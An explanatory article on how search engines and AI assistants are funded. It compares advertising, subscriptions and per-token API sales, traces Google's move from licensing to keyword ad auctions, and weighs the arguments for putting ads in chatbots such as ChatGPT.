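# Advertising, subscriptions and metered sales as ways to fund search engines and AI assistants

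## Who pays for search and for AI assistants

A search engine finds web pages and ranks them. An AI assistant, or chatbot, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini or Anthropic's Claude, writes an answer using a large language model, a program that has learned from a vast amount of text. Both are expensive to build and run, and companies recover the money in two main ways. In an advertising-funded model, firms pay to appear in front of users, who pay little or nothing. In direct sales, users pay a fixed monthly fee or a charge for each use. Google built its search business on advertising. AI providers started with direct sales, but in February 2026 OpenAI also began to put ads in ChatGPT.

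### One question, four ways to pay

Suppose a traveller searches Google for a hotel in Vienna. Google charges her nothing, but it includes sponsored listings from hotels and booking sites among the results. If she clicks one, the advertiser pays Google a price set by auction. If she clicks only ordinary results, Google usually earns nothing from the search.

Next the traveller asks ChatGPT on its free plan. The model writes a few paragraphs about neighbourhoods and prices, and a box labelled "sponsored" below them may show a hotel. *Which AI Chatbots Show Ads?* (Zoltan, 2026) gives a weekend in Vienna as an example of a chat that could bring up a hotel ad. Depending on what the hotel has bought, it pays OpenAI when the ad appears on her screen or only when she clicks it.

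A subscription charges a fixed monthly fee for access, usually up to a usage limit. ChatGPT Plus, for example, costs $20 a month in the United States. A subscriber who asks it about hotels gets an answer without ads, and no hotel pays anything. Her bill would be the same if she never asked about hotels. Some subscriptions still include ads. ChatGPT Go costs $8 a month and shows them, so OpenAI earns money from both Go users and advertisers.

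Finally she opens the website of a travel company with its own booking helper. The company rents the helper's language model from an AI provider through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program send requests to another. The provider bills the company for every token the model reads or writes. A token is a piece of text, often shorter than a word. If the provider charges $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written, and the model reads 3,000 tokens (the traveller's question and a list of available rooms) and writes 400, the company owes 0.6 cents plus 0.4 cents, or one cent, as soon as the model answers. The traveller never sees that bill, which the company hopes to recover from her booking. Such payments from developers and businesses are called API revenue.

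### What an ad earns and what an answer costs

Advertisers want the Vienna question because of its commercial intent, meaning the signs in a query or conversation that the person may soon buy something. A question about the causes of the First World War has almost none. A search engine has to infer intent from a few words, while an assistant may have a whole conversation. *Google Gemini job listing details plans for ads based on chat context* (Horne, 2026) describes an opening for an engineering director at Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind. The director's team would develop models that combine clues from several messages to detect when a user might be looking to buy, and then match the user with offers.

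Ads are commonly priced by CPM, the price per thousand times an ad appears (the M is the Roman numeral), or by CPC, the price per click. If a hotel buys at a CPM of $20, each appearance costs it 2 cents. If 10 people in every thousand click, the hotel pays the equivalent of a $2 CPC. If only 5 click, it still pays $20 under CPM, or $4 a click, whereas at a CPC of $2 it would pay $10 and the seller would lose half its income. The risk that people don't click therefore falls on the advertiser under CPM and on the platform under CPC. OpenAI sells ads both ways. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe* (2026) introduces a further option, in which the system aims ads at people likely to do what the advertiser ultimately wants, such as make a purchase.

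A platform's income from ads also depends on ad load, the number of ads a user sees for a given amount of use. Google is raising ad load in AI Mode, a part of Google Search. AI Mode breaks a question into many related searches and replies in prose instead of a ranked list, according to *Explaining AI Mode* (Rijo, 2026). *Google AI Mode is getting more ads* (Sood, 2026) reports that Google introduced ads on follow-up questions in the United States in October 2026. A person who asks about laptops and then narrows the choice to those under $1,000 may now see sponsored results at both steps.

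Price and ad load together give revenue per user, which is revenue over a period divided by the number of users. If the traveller asks a free chatbot 100 questions a month and sees ads with 10 of the answers, at 2 cents each, she brings in 20 cents a month, or $2.40 a year. The figure means little without the period and the kind of user it covers. If an assistant has no ads and one user in twenty pays $20 a month, its revenue is $20 a month per paying user but $1 a month per user overall. Confusing the two can distort a comparison with an ad-funded assistant by a factor of twenty.

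This revenue has to cover inference cost, the cost of the computing needed to produce a model's answers. If an answer costs a tenth of a cent, the traveller's 100 questions cost 10 cents, and her ads bring in 10 cents more than that. At half a cent an answer, the same ads leave the provider 30 cents short. These figures are all invented for easy arithmetic. Subscriptions have a related problem because heavy users pay the same fee as light ones, which is one reason for usage limits. Metered sales avoid this problem as long as the price per token stays above the cost. The free plan is the most at risk of costing more than it earns. Bonifacic (2026), in the explainer *ChatGPT*, reported that free users can now send ChatGPT unlimited text messages, and each message adds cost but adds revenue only when an ad appears.

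Fast-growing companies often report an annualized run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to twelve months. If a firm opens in June and takes in $2 million that month, $3 million in July and $5 million in August, its run rate based on August is $60 million, but it has earned only $10 million. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) put ChatGPT's ads at a run rate of $1 billion less than 200 days after launch, so that figure is not a full year's revenue. If OpenAI scaled up a single month, the ads brought in about $83 million that month.

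Willingness to pay is the most a person or firm would give for something, and consumer surplus is the difference between that amount and the price. If the traveller would pay up to $30 a month for an assistant and the price is $20, her surplus is $10. Her brother would pay at most $5, so he doesn't subscribe, and the provider earns nothing from him even if serving him would cost only a dollar. A free plan with ads would let him use the assistant and give him a surplus of $5, minus whatever he would pay to avoid the ads. It would also give his sister a reason to drop her subscription.

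### Why one side can get the product for nothing

A company may give an expensive product to the people who want it and charge somebody else. Economists' standard explanation is the theory of two-sided markets. In such a market, a business serves two groups that have some use for each other, and it has to attract both. Newspapers serve readers and advertisers, and payment cards serve shoppers and shops.

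*Two-Sided Markets* (Rochet and Tirole, 2005) defines a two-sided market precisely. In its model, a platform charges the buyer *a*<sub>B</sub> and the seller *a*<sub>S</sub> each time the two interact, for a total of *a* = *a*<sub>B</sub> + *a*<sub>S</sub>. The market is two-sided if shifting some of the charge from one side to the other, with the total fixed, changes the number of interactions, and one-sided if it doesn't. In a two-sided market, the platform therefore has to get the split right as well as the total.

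Rochet and Tirole use value-added tax as an example of a charge whose split between buyer and seller makes no difference. Whether the law collects the tax from the shop or from the customer, the price on the label adjusts and both end up in the same position. The split does matter for an ad on a search page. If the total charge is 2 cents for each ad a traveller reads and the hotel pays it, travellers search freely and see many ads. If Google charged the traveller instead and let the hotel advertise free, it would collect the same sum per ad, but most travellers would leave and there would be far fewer ads to collect on. The hotel could in principle refund each traveller her 2 cents, but the cost of arranging millions of tiny refunds would cancel out the benefit. Rochet and Tirole describe the same obstacle for websites that would like to pass small charges on to their visitors.

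When the traveller decides whether to search, she considers what the search is worth to her, not what her presence is worth to a hotel with empty rooms. The platform does consider the hotel's benefit, because it can charge the hotel for it, so it has a reason to charge her less than it would if she were its only customer. Her price may be zero or even negative. Card companies, for example, charge shops a fee on each purchase and give some cardholders cash back. Rochet and Tirole note that managers often make little profit, or deliberately take a loss, on one side of the market and recover their costs on the other.

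Users who pay nothing still matter to the business. In a later comment on competition law, Rochet objected to treating media markets as one-sided merely because most of the money comes from advertisers. Advertisers would not pay if there were no readers or viewers to reach. A search engine that drives users away with too many ads loses the audience it sells to advertisers.

An assistant funded only by subscriptions is an ordinary seller with one group of customers. Once it carries ads, it becomes two-sided, and users who pay nothing bring in income from advertisers. The theory explains why charging users nothing can make sense, but not whether the income will cover the costs. *An Economic Framework for Generative Engines* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) says that an engine that writes its answers has substantial inference costs, while traditional search was comparatively cheap to serve.

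### Who uses which model in late 2026

Few of the large companies rely on one source of money. Google sells subscriptions to its AI plans and ads in Search, including AI Mode and the AI Overviews that summarize results. Its separate Gemini app has no ads so far, though the job listing suggests that Google is preparing for them. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) promises to tell users if the company starts to use their Gemini chats for ads. OpenAI uses every funding model. It shows ads on ChatGPT's Free and Go plans, in 89 countries by Zoltan's count, and sells consumer subscriptions, business contracts and metered access to its API. Anthropic pledged in February 2026 to keep Claude free of ads and concentrates on business customers, as Simon observes in *Advertising was always going to come for AI chatbots*. Meta puts no ads in its assistant, Meta AI, but outside the European Union,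 the United Kingdom and South Korea it uses what people tell the assistant to choose their ads on Facebook and Instagram. Microsoft shows ads in its Copilot assistant to signed-in users who have no subscription to Microsoft 365, its office software.

### Three positions and what divides them

The case for advertising starts with people who do not pay. Simon argues that most people do not pay for a chatbot, that many probably never will, and that business contracts cannot make up the shortfall quickly enough. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) makes the case in terms of access, saying that ads help to fund the costly infrastructure that free and cheap plans need.

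Those who favour direct sales reply that an assistant should serve only the person using it. If only the traveller pays, the provider has no financial reason to favour any hotel, and it can concentrate on work that people and firms value enough to buy.

OpenAI now runs roughly a mixed system, with ads for users who will not pay and no ads for those who will. Zhang and colleagues model this choice mathematically. In their model, an engine decides for each query whether to attach an ad, and it should do so only when the immediate gain exceeds the long-run value of leaving the ad out. The model assumes that ads drive some users away for good and make a subscription more attractive to those who stay. Because these reactions are assumed, the model can show what the right mixture depends on, but not what that mixture is for ChatGPT or any other service.

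Much of the disagreement is about four questions of fact. One is how much advertisers will pay for conversations. People ask assistants to find hotels, but they also ask for help with essays, code and disputes with landlords. Longer messages are worth more to an advertiser only if enough of them lead to a purchase.

Another question is how ads affect an assistant's answers. OpenAI says that advertisers cannot influence what ChatGPT writes. Zoltan replies that nobody outside the company can verify this, and that users might trust an assistant less if it showed ads, even if its answers stayed the same.

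Profit also depends on how much each user costs to serve. In the invented example above, raising the cost of an answer from a tenth of a cent to half a cent turned a profit into a loss. Real costs vary with the model, the length of the answer and the user's habits.

The fourth dispute is about the revenue ceiling, the most a source could yield given the size of the budgets it draws on and the share a provider can keep. The advertising budget is fairly well known. Simon cites a forecast by WPP Media, an advertising group, of $1.14 trillion in worldwide ad revenue for 2025, excluding American political ads. A tenth of that would be $114 billion a year, most of which would have to come from what advertisers now spend elsewhere. The budget for direct sales is harder to put a limit on. It includes what households will spend on a subscription, what firms spend on software and, if AI systems can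 do enough of the work, part of what firms now spend on wages.

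## Why search engines sold advertising and not searches

When Sergey Brin and Larry Page built the first version of Google at Stanford University, advertising already funded most commercial search engines. The two students thought this made search worse, and explained why in an appendix to *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine* (Brin and Page, 1998), the paper that described Google to other researchers. But they began selling ads less than two years after founding the company.

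### The founders' warning

Google's prototype ranked pages with PageRank, which counts the links to a page and gives more weight to links from important pages. One of its top results for "cellular phone" was a study of how phone calls distract drivers. Brin and Page thought an engine that took money for phone ads would have trouble defending that result to its advertisers. They expected advertising-funded engines to be "inherently biased towards the advertisers and away from the needs of the consumers".

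Brin and Page had also noticed that a major engine did not return a large airline's homepage when someone typed in the airline's name. The airline had bought an expensive ad tied to that name, and a better engine would have made the ad unnecessary. They showed that the engine's owner stood to lose money by fixing the problem, but not that the owner had left the page out on purpose. They were especially worried about bias too slight to notice, such as a small boost for friendly companies, because even experts find it very hard to judge how good a search engine is.

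Despite their criticism of advertising, Brin and Page did not propose charging searchers. They wanted a competitive, transparent search engine in the academic world, and accepted that some ads would remain however good search became, since companies will always pay to win customers from a rival or to announce something new.

### Google's first customers

Google started out selling searches to other websites. Brin and Page had no business model in mind at first, according to *The Economics of Internet Search* (Varian, 2006), a lecture by Hal Varian, who became Google's chief economist. They offered PageRank to Yahoo for $1 million, but Yahoo turned them down.

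Google began licensing its search engine to other websites in early 1999, according to its *Form S-1* (2004), the prospectus for its initial public offering. Portals such as Yahoo, which offered news, email and search in one place, paid Google and let their visitors search for free. These direct sales were much like today's API revenue, and they started very small. Google's revenue for all of 1999 was about $220,000, socalTECH (2004) reported from the prospectus.

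In early 2000 Google's sales staff began to offer text ads matched to what people searched for, priced by the number of times they appeared. At the end of that year the company launched AdWords, a self-service system in which any business could place such ads online. Revenue for 2000 was $19.1 million, according to Publishers Weekly (2005). For the next three years the prospectus has a full breakdown, after Google's payments to partner sites that carried its ads:

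| Year | Advertising | Licensing and other | Advertising's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | $66.9 million | $19.5 million | 77% |
| 2002 | $319.3 million | $28.6 million | 92% |
| 2003 | $916.6 million | $45.3 million | 95% |

Google's licensing revenue more than doubled in two years, but its advertising revenue grew almost fourteenfold. The Register (2004) reported that, by the time of the prospectus, the contract to supply Yahoo with searches brought in less than 3% of Google's revenue. Google attributed the growth in advertising mainly to more ads and clicks rather than higher fees. No advertiser accounted for more than 3% of revenue.

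### From paid listings to an auction for clicks

From 1994, websites mostly sold ads per thousand showings, under contracts negotiated case by case. *Internet Advertising and the Generalized Second-Price Auction* (Edelman, Ostrovsky and Schwarz, 2006) puts the typical minimum contract at a few thousand dollars a month, which a small shop could not afford. Websites also showed each banner ad to everyone who visited the page, whether or not they had any use for the product.

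GoTo.com introduced a different system in 1997, according to Edelman and colleagues. An advertiser chose a keyword, bid for it and paid only when someone clicked. At first GoTo auctioned the search results, so the highest bidder appeared first. Varian explains in his lecture that this didn't work very well because a company's willingness to pay for a position is a poor guide to its page's relevance. GoTo moved the auction to ads that accompanied ordinary results, changed its name to Overture, and supplied ads to Yahoo and MSN. Its decision to stop selling results fits the theory of two-sided markets.

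Overture charged each advertiser what it had bid, and this made prices unstable. Edelman and colleagues give an example with two ad slots, which draw 200 and 100 clicks an hour. Three advertisers value a click at $10, $4 and $2. The $4 advertiser bids $2.01, just enough to be sure of a slot. The $10 advertiser then needs to bid only $2.02 to get the better slot. The $4 advertiser responds with $2.03, the $10 advertiser bids $2.04, and the price keeps climbing.

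At about $3 a click, the better slot is worth barely more to the $4 advertiser than the other one. It would make 200 × ($4 − $3) = $200 an hour in the better slot and 100 × ($4 − $2.01) = $199 in the other at $2.01. Once the price goes any higher, the $4 advertiser lowers its bid to $2.01, the $10 advertiser lowers its own to $2.02, and the bids start climbing again. This gave advertisers a reason to buy software that changed their bids faster than a rival could. If only the $10 advertiser has such software, the $4 advertiser can never hold the better slot, so it bids $2.01 and takes the other. The engine then collects about $605 an hour, however much the top advertisers value their clicks.

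Google's system, introduced in February 2002, charges each advertiser the least it must pay to keep its position. If the three advertisers bid $10, $4 and $2, the first pays $4 a click and the second pays $2, for a total of $1,000 an hour. Neither gains by lowering its bid by a few cents. Economists call this a generalized second-price auction. Varian credits it to two Google employees, Salar Kamangar and Eric Veach, who had watched Overture and thought they could improve on it. He describes the pricing rule as an engineering decision, because advertisers would otherwise have kept checking and cutting their bids, putting a heavy load on Google's servers.

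Google sold the ads at the top of the page at negotiated prices until the start of 2004, when it began auctioning them too. Edelman and colleagues report that such auctions produced more than 98% of Google's $6.14 billion in revenue in 2005, before payments to partner sites.

### How the auction sets a price

*How auctions set ad prices* (Varian, 2008), a post on Google's official blog, breaks the process into five steps:

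1. Each advertiser enters keywords, ads and bids. A bid is the most it will pay for a click.
2. When someone searches, Google finds all the ads whose keywords match the query.
3. Google ranks these ads by a combination of the bid and a quality score, which measures how relevant the ad is to the searcher.
4. The highest-ranked ad gets the most prominent position, the next ad gets the next position, and so on.
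5. If the searcher clicks an ad, the advertiser pays the smallest amount that would have kept its position.

Google originally based the quality score on the click rate, the share of people who click an ad when they see it. Here is an invented auction for a page with room for one ad, with the click rate as the quality score:

| Advertiser | Bid per click | Click rate | Bid × click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
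| A | $4 | 5% | 0.20 |
| B | $3 | 8% | 0.24 |
| C | $1 | 10% | 0.10 |

The score in the last column is the amount, in dollars, Google could expect to earn from showing the ad once if the advertiser paid its full bid. B wins because its score is higher, although A bid more. *Position Auctions* (Varian, 2005) gives the price per click as the runner-up's score divided by the winner's click rate. B therefore pays 0.20 ÷ 0.08 = $2.50 a click, the bid at which it would have tied with A. A thousand showings bring 80 clicks, and Google earns $200.

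If Google ranked ads by bid alone, A would win and pay B's bid of $3. A thousand showings would bring only 50 clicks and $150. Google therefore has a financial reason to prefer ads that people want to click, which partly answers Brin and Page. But the score only compares ads with each other, so it gives Google no reason to show the study about distracted drivers.

With a single slot, advertisers do best to bid what a click is worth to them. If B values a click at $3 but bids $2.40, its score falls to 0.192 and it loses a click that would have earned it a 50-cent profit. A could win by bidding $5, but would then pay 0.24 ÷ 0.05 = $4.80 for a click worth $4 to it.

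Edelman and colleagues prove that when there are several slots, advertisers do not always do best by bidding what a click is worth to them. Suppose the lower slot in their example drew 190 clicks an hour instead of 100. The advertiser that values a click at $10 would make 200 × ($10 − $4) = $1,200 an hour in the upper slot but 190 × ($10 − $2) = $1,520 in the lower one, so it should bid less than $4.

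Rival bidders can push the price much higher. If B were the only bidder in the invented auction, it would pay the minimum, which was 5 cents a click in 2004, and a thousand showings would earn Google $4 instead of $200. In a similar example from Varian's lecture, two slots draw 100 and 80 clicks a day, and every advertiser values a click at 50 cents. Two advertisers pay a total of $18 a day. When a third joins, there are more advertisers than slots, so the price rises to 50 cents a click and the total rises to $90.

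### Why searchers paid nothing

Answering one more search cost a search engine very little. Its main expenses were the index, the software and the data centres, which it needed whether it answered a thousand searches or a million. Google's cost of revenues, mostly the cost of running its data centres, was $121.8 million in 2003, only 12.7% of its revenue. That figure includes some card fees and partner payments and excludes research and sales staff, so it doesn't measure the cost of a search.

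Kagi, an ad-free search engine that sells subscriptions, disagrees that search is cheap to operate. In an undated customer survey that appears to be its own, the company said that its AI operations cost 10 to 100 times less than search queries. Kagi gets some of its results from larger engines, so its costs may reflect what a small company pays for access to them.

Low costs made free search possible but not necessary, because a flat monthly fee also suits a product that is expensive to build and cheap to run. However, anyone put off by a fee would have cost almost nothing to serve and might have clicked on an ad.

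Competition from free engines better explains why Google could not charge. A searcher in 1999 would have judged a fee by how much better Google was than the free engine she already used, not by what search itself was worth to her. Varian cites a 2005 survey in which 56% of people who used search engines used more than one, so switching was evidently easy. This doesn't explain why the earlier engines were free, though. They were free because competition tends to push a price down towards the cost of serving one more customer, which in search was close to zero.

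Single searches are also hard to sell. The searcher doesn't know what the results are worth until she has read them, and she may not know even then, if Brin and Page were right that experts struggle to compare search engines. Even a charge of a cent or two would require an account, a means of payment and a small decision each time. A monthly subscription avoids most of these problems, and a free trial lets people form at least a rough opinion before they pay. The problems therefore explain why nobody sold searches one by one to the public, but they do much less to explain why the large engines did not sell subscriptions.

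### Why advertisers paid so much

Most searches are worth nothing to an advertiser, and a few are worth a lot. A flat fee has to be low enough for people who mostly look up football scores, whereas an auction charges sellers for the searches they compete for and leaves the rest free. If someone makes 500 searches in a month and 10 of them show an ad that earns 20 cents per showing, as in the invented auction, she brings in $2. If she plans a wedding the next month and 100 of her searches show such an ad, she brings in $20 without having to decide whether search is worth $20 to her.

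Selling through ads is expensive, which limits how many searches are valuable to advertisers. Varian estimated in 2006 that about 3% of people who saw a good ad clicked on it, and that about 3% of those who clicked bought something, so fewer than one viewer in a thousand became a customer. At 50 cents a click, the seller spends about $17 on ads for each sale. A shop that makes $5 on a book cannot afford that, but a hotel or an insurer probably can.

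Search engines also let sellers advertise to people at the moment they showed interest. Someone who types "Hawaii" into a search engine may want a holiday there, and a travel agent can pay to reach her then. A newspaper or television advertiser has to pay for a large audience in which few people are planning such a trip. Varian argues that search ads are among the most effective kinds of advertising for this reason, even though few of the people who see them buy. Paying by the click made this advantage easy to check, because advertisers could compare their spending on a keyword with their sales.

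In *Position Auctions*, Varian estimated that advertisers valued a click on one keyword at around a dollar and paid around 50 cents for it. He had no records of their sales and inferred the values from their bids, assuming that they bid sensibly. The assumption fit the data fairly well. In a random sample of 2,425 Google auctions, he had to adjust the measures of ad quality by an average of only 5.8% to make the bids consistent with his model.

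The value of queries to advertisers and the intent they reveal explain search advertising revenue better than low running costs or free competitors do. Search engines in the 1990s also had low running costs and were free to use, but many sold banner ads that were not matched to the query. However, the auction cannot be credited with all of Google's growth after 2002. Google said that better results had brought in more searches and that the switch to pay-per-click had brought in many more advertisers. The published figures do not separate the two effects.

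### What people would demand to give up search

Advertisers pay search engines a tiny amount compared with the value that people place on search. Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers (2019), in *Using massive online choice experiments to measure changes in well-being*, asked a representative sample of American internet users whether they would give up all search engines for a year in return for a certain sum. Each person answered one question, and the researchers varied the sum between people to find the amount at which half would accept. In 2017 this median was $17,530 (95% confidence interval $13,947 to $22,080). Email came second at $8,414 and online maps third at $3,648.

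Estimates of what a search engine earns from each user are far lower than the median sum in the survey. 404 Media's *Friendship Ended With GOOGLE Now KAGI Is My Best Friend* quotes Kagi's claim that engines with ads make almost $300 a year per user. Kagi has an interest in a high figure because it makes its own fee look modest. Even so, the survey's median is nearly 60 times as large.

The survey doesn't show that Google could have charged thousands of dollars, because it asked about losing every search engine at once, and no single company can take them all away. A freelance translator might demand $17,000 to go without search for a year, because she would lose work. But if Google charged her that much, she would use Bing. If Google is worth $5 a month more to her than Bing, she will pay at most $5 a month for it while Bing is free.

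People also tend to demand more for giving something up than they would pay to get it. A household with $300 a month to spare can refuse an offer of $17,000 to give up a service, even though it could not pay $17,530 a year for one. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that the gap can be very large for free digital goods, because people aren't used to paying for them and may name a low price in protest. Even for video, which many people pay for, the median sum demanded for giving it up was $1,173 a year, while subscriptions cost $120 to $240.

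Finally, answers to the search survey had no consequences for the people who gave them. The same researchers ran a stricter experiment on Facebook, in which they put the choice of one participant in 200 into effect and paid only after checking that the person had stayed off Facebook for a month. In 2017, the median amount people wanted for giving up Facebook for a month was $37.76, or about $450 a year if multiplied by twelve. Yet the hypothetical survey put a year without any social media at only $322. The samples differed (the experiment included only Facebook users), and people may not want twelve times as much for a year as for a month. But Facebook alone should not be worth more than all social media together, so it seems unwise to rely on the exact figures.

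The survey is good evidence that searchers enjoy a large consumer surplus. It can't settle whether ads or fees would capture more of it.

### The engines that charged

Kagi has tested paid search on a small scale. It charges $5 a month for 300 searches, $10 for unlimited searches and $25 for a plan with more advanced AI, according to its *Pricing* page. It passed 50,000 paying subscribers in June 2025, which it announced in *More than 50,000 reasons we keep building*. By November 2026 Kagi's front page listed more than 75,000, an increase of about half in a year and a half, from a very low base. If each subscriber paid $10 a month, Kagi would take in $9 million a year, less than half of what Google earned from licensing and other sales in 2001.

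The fee looks better when calculated per search. When Kagi had 62,191 members, its statistics page showed 1,063,200 searches in a day, or about 17 per member. At $10 a month, that is roughly $20 per thousand searches. An ad with Varian's click rate of 3% and a price of 50 cents a click earns $15 per thousand showings. Two such ads on a page would earn more than Kagi's fee, but only on searches that interest advertisers. A fee of $10 a month also comes to only $120 a year, less than half of the $300 per user that Kagi says other engines make from ads. If Kagi is right, an engine that replaced its ads with this fee would lose revenue even if every user stayed and paid.

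Few people have ever tried Kagi, and this may matter more than its price. Kagi reported at the time that it gained 30 to 50 new accounts a day in its first three months, and that about 20% of new accounts went on to pay. That share would surely fall if Kagi reached a wider public, because people who seek out an obscure paid search engine are unusually likely to want one. Kagi buys no ads and relies on word of mouth, but members had found it hard to recommend an engine that their friends could not try without an account. In November 2026 Kagi therefore let anyone make their first 50 searches without one (Kagi's *Changelog*, 2026).

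Neeva, an ad-free search engine that sold subscriptions, closed its search service in 2023. One of its founders, Sridhar Ramaswamy, had run Google's advertising business. The founders said persuading people to pay had been easier than persuading them to try a new search engine.

Both companies had to compete with a free engine that was already on people's phones and computers, and Google pays browser and phone makers to keep it there. We can't infer from their experience what people would pay if every engine charged, but it suggests that a company would find it very hard to build a mass-market subscription business in search while a good free engine remained.

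### Which reasons apply to AI assistants

Search was free partly because each query cost little to serve. The same reasoning applies to assistants only if ads can cover the cost of inference. Competition from free rivals applies more directly, since several large companies offer assistants at no charge. But how much a provider can charge depends on how much better its paid model is than the free ones, and on whether customers can tell. In search, the difference was evidently too small for most people to pay for. Some users already pay $20 a month for ChatGPT, so the difference is large enough at least for them.

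Charging businesses for each use has proved manageable. Developers pay by the token and can often test whether the model did the job, for example by running the code it wrote. A person who asks for advice about a rash, like Brin and Page's searcher, has no easy way to know how good the answer was.

Advertising was lucrative for search engines, but it depends on conditions that an assistant may not meet. The conversation has to include a moment when the user might buy something, and several sellers have to want to advertise at that moment. Otherwise the price will fall towards the minimum, as it does in an auction with one bidder. If advertisers pay by the click, the user also has to leave the conversation to visit the seller. People click on a search page because it only lists places to go next, and an assistant that answers the question fully gives them less reason to leave.

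## The case for funding AI assistants with advertising

Supporters of advertising think an AI assistant can sell ads on better terms than a search engine. Eric Seufert, a digital advertising analyst who runs the trade publication and podcast Mobile Dev Memo, has argued this at length. OpenAI defends its ads on different grounds, saying they fund access to ChatGPT for people who would otherwise have little or none. Seufert's argument is about revenue, and a company could succeed at raising revenue without widening access, or the reverse.

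### Two sources of money

Seufert set out the basic argument in *Obviously, OpenAI will monetize with ads*, published in Mobile Dev Memo in May 2025, eight months before OpenAI announced its ads. He begins by noting that only 4% of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users subscribed at the time. By October 2025 it had 800 million weekly users, including a reported 35 million on the Plus and Pro plans, according to *ChatGPT Shows Ads*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The paying share was still about 4% after the audience had grown by 60%.

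Some of the users who don't pay now will pay for a cheaper plan. Muppidi reported in *OpenAI Sees $8 ChatGPT Driving Consumer Subscribers to 122 Million This Year* that OpenAI forecast 122 million consumer subscribers for 2026, mainly because of its $8 plan. That would be about a tenth of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users. But the $8 plan carries ads, so advertisers reach its subscribers too.

Seufert's next premise is that subscriptions and ads draw on different people's money. Users pay for a subscription based on what they think the assistant is worth, while firms bid in an ad auction based on what they think a moment of the user's attention is worth. The traveller's brother would pay at most $5 a month for an assistant. If he spends an evening asking it about a broken boiler, a heating company that stands to make $600 on a new one might pay $10 for a click, twice the most he would pay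 for a month.

The last premise concerns reach. When billions of people use a product for everything, other businesses can usually earn more from their attention than the product's owner can. ChatGPT does not install boilers, for example, but when a user asks about them, it can sell an ad to a company that does. Charging users for access would only shrink the audience for such ads. Seufert concludes that if a company wants to maximize revenue and could reach billions of people, advertising "stands alone as its optimal monetization strategy".

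Ben Thompson made a similar case to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman* (March 2025), published in Thompson's business newsletter, Stratechery. He argued that ads bring in more users and also more revenue from each one, since people who use the product more see more ads and don't have to cut back to save money.

Seufert's argument is against relying on subscriptions alone. None of these premises implies that ads should replace subscriptions. If ads and subscriptions bring in money from different payers, a company can collect from both. Seufert accepted this in 2026, when he wrote that a company can do so by combining ads with an ad-free premium plan.

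### Two kinds of information about a user

In *Understanding the privileged position of chatbot advertising*, a September 2026 episode of the Mobile Dev Memo podcast, Seufert compares types of advertising by how much people reveal about what they want to buy simply by using the product, and by how well the platform can use data about what they do elsewhere.

Such data often comes from a "pixel", a small piece of code that a shop puts on its website. When someone buys a tent there, the pixel sends a record of the sale to the ad platform, which tries to match it to a user's account. The platform can then look for users who resemble the buyer and show them ads for the tent, even if they have never mentioned camping. Shops can also upload lists of their customers.

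| Where the ad appears | Intent revealed by use | Use of data from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine | Strong, but squeezed into a few words | Possible, but the query limits which ads fit |
| Social media feed | Usually weak | Strong, and almost any product can appear |
| AI assistant | Strong, and often clearer as the conversation goes on | Potentially as strong as on social media |

Online shops also learn a lot about what their visitors want, but only about the goods they sell, whereas people discuss almost anything with an assistant.

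Seufert illustrates the first dimension with two questions about Disney World. One asks for hotels on the resort's monorail in August 2025, and any search engine can sell ads against it. The other asks how to get back and forth without a car, but the person asking probably has a hotel to choose as well. An assistant can ask where the family plans to stay, whether there are children, how long the trip is and whether convenience is worth a higher price. After a few replies, the family may be choosing between a hotel on the monorail and a cheaper one with a shuttle, and both hotels would want to advertise to them at that point. Seufert thinks the unit to sell is therefore the whole session, or even several sessions, rather than the opening question. The example shows how a conversation can become valuable to advertisers, but not how often this happens.

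When a conversation has nothing to do with buying, Seufert would have the assistant choose an ad using data about the user instead. Someone who asks about the First World War might see an ad for running shoes because a shoe shop's data suggests that she would buy them. Social media companies already sell most of their ads this way, and Seufert doubts that users mind an unrelated ad if the product interests them. He calls the assistant's freedom to match an ad to the conversation, match it to the person or show no ad its privileged position.

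He also argues that assistants can make up for any clicks they lose by giving full replies, because they have more opportunities to show ads. Search engine users leave and make any later decisions on someone else's site. With an assistant, a user can compare hotels, pick dates and arrange transport without leaving, and an ad can appear at each step. These extra ads make up for the missing clicks only if they lead to enough purchases.

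OpenAI has built many of the tools that Seufert's argument requires. He reports that it introduced a pixel in May 2026 and, by July, customer lists and a system that aims ads at likely buyers. But OpenAI said in August that its ads use the current conversation and, in some countries and depending on the user's settings, wider ChatGPT activity. Ads unrelated to the chat are still more Seufert's proposal than OpenAI's stated practice. He describes his argument as a claim about potential "under optimal conditions", which include enough competing advertisers and reliable measurement. He takes the $1 billion run rate as early support for it.

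### Ads as a way to route demand

Seufert also argues that ads serve existing demand rather than create it. He calls an ad channel "a demand highway", which should take that demand to the product that best satisfies it. At any moment, very few people both want a particular product and can afford it, and the ad system is meant to find them.

If a canoe maker has to show its ad to 5,000 people to find two buyers and makes $60 from each, it can pay at most 2.4 cents per showing without losing money. If an assistant can tell who is planning a river trip, the same two buyers might turn up among 500 people, and the canoe maker could pay up to 24 cents per showing, even though the other 498 people don't buy. Seufert expects such advertisers to spend more in total, so assistants would not just take existing ad spending from Google and Meta. He adds that AI makes specialized products cheaper to create,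 which leaves finding the right buyers as the harder problem.

Economic theory offers some support for this. In *You Will*, Greenwood, Ma and Yorukoglu model an economy in which advertising pays for free media. Firms in the model advertise too much when they cannot target potential buyers perfectly, so better targeting should reduce waste. When the model is fitted to the American economy, digital advertising raises welfare significantly.

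Routing describes the boiler ad well, because the brother needs a boiler anyway, but it fits less well when an ad wins a customer from an equally good rival. Brin and Page expected companies to keep buying ads of that second kind however good search became. The auction also doesn't directly measure which product suits the user best, so a hotel with high profit margins may outbid a better one. Seufert describes what an efficient channel would do, which doesn't establish that ChatGPT's auction is efficient.

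### OpenAI's argument from access

In *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), Fidji Simo, who runs OpenAI's applications business, argued that ads would let more people use ChatGPT without paying or with fewer limits. She wrote that who gets access to powerful AI will determine whether it expands opportunity or reinforces existing divides. When the ad test began in February, OpenAI made the trade-off explicit by letting people on the free plan turn ads off in return for fewer free messages a day.

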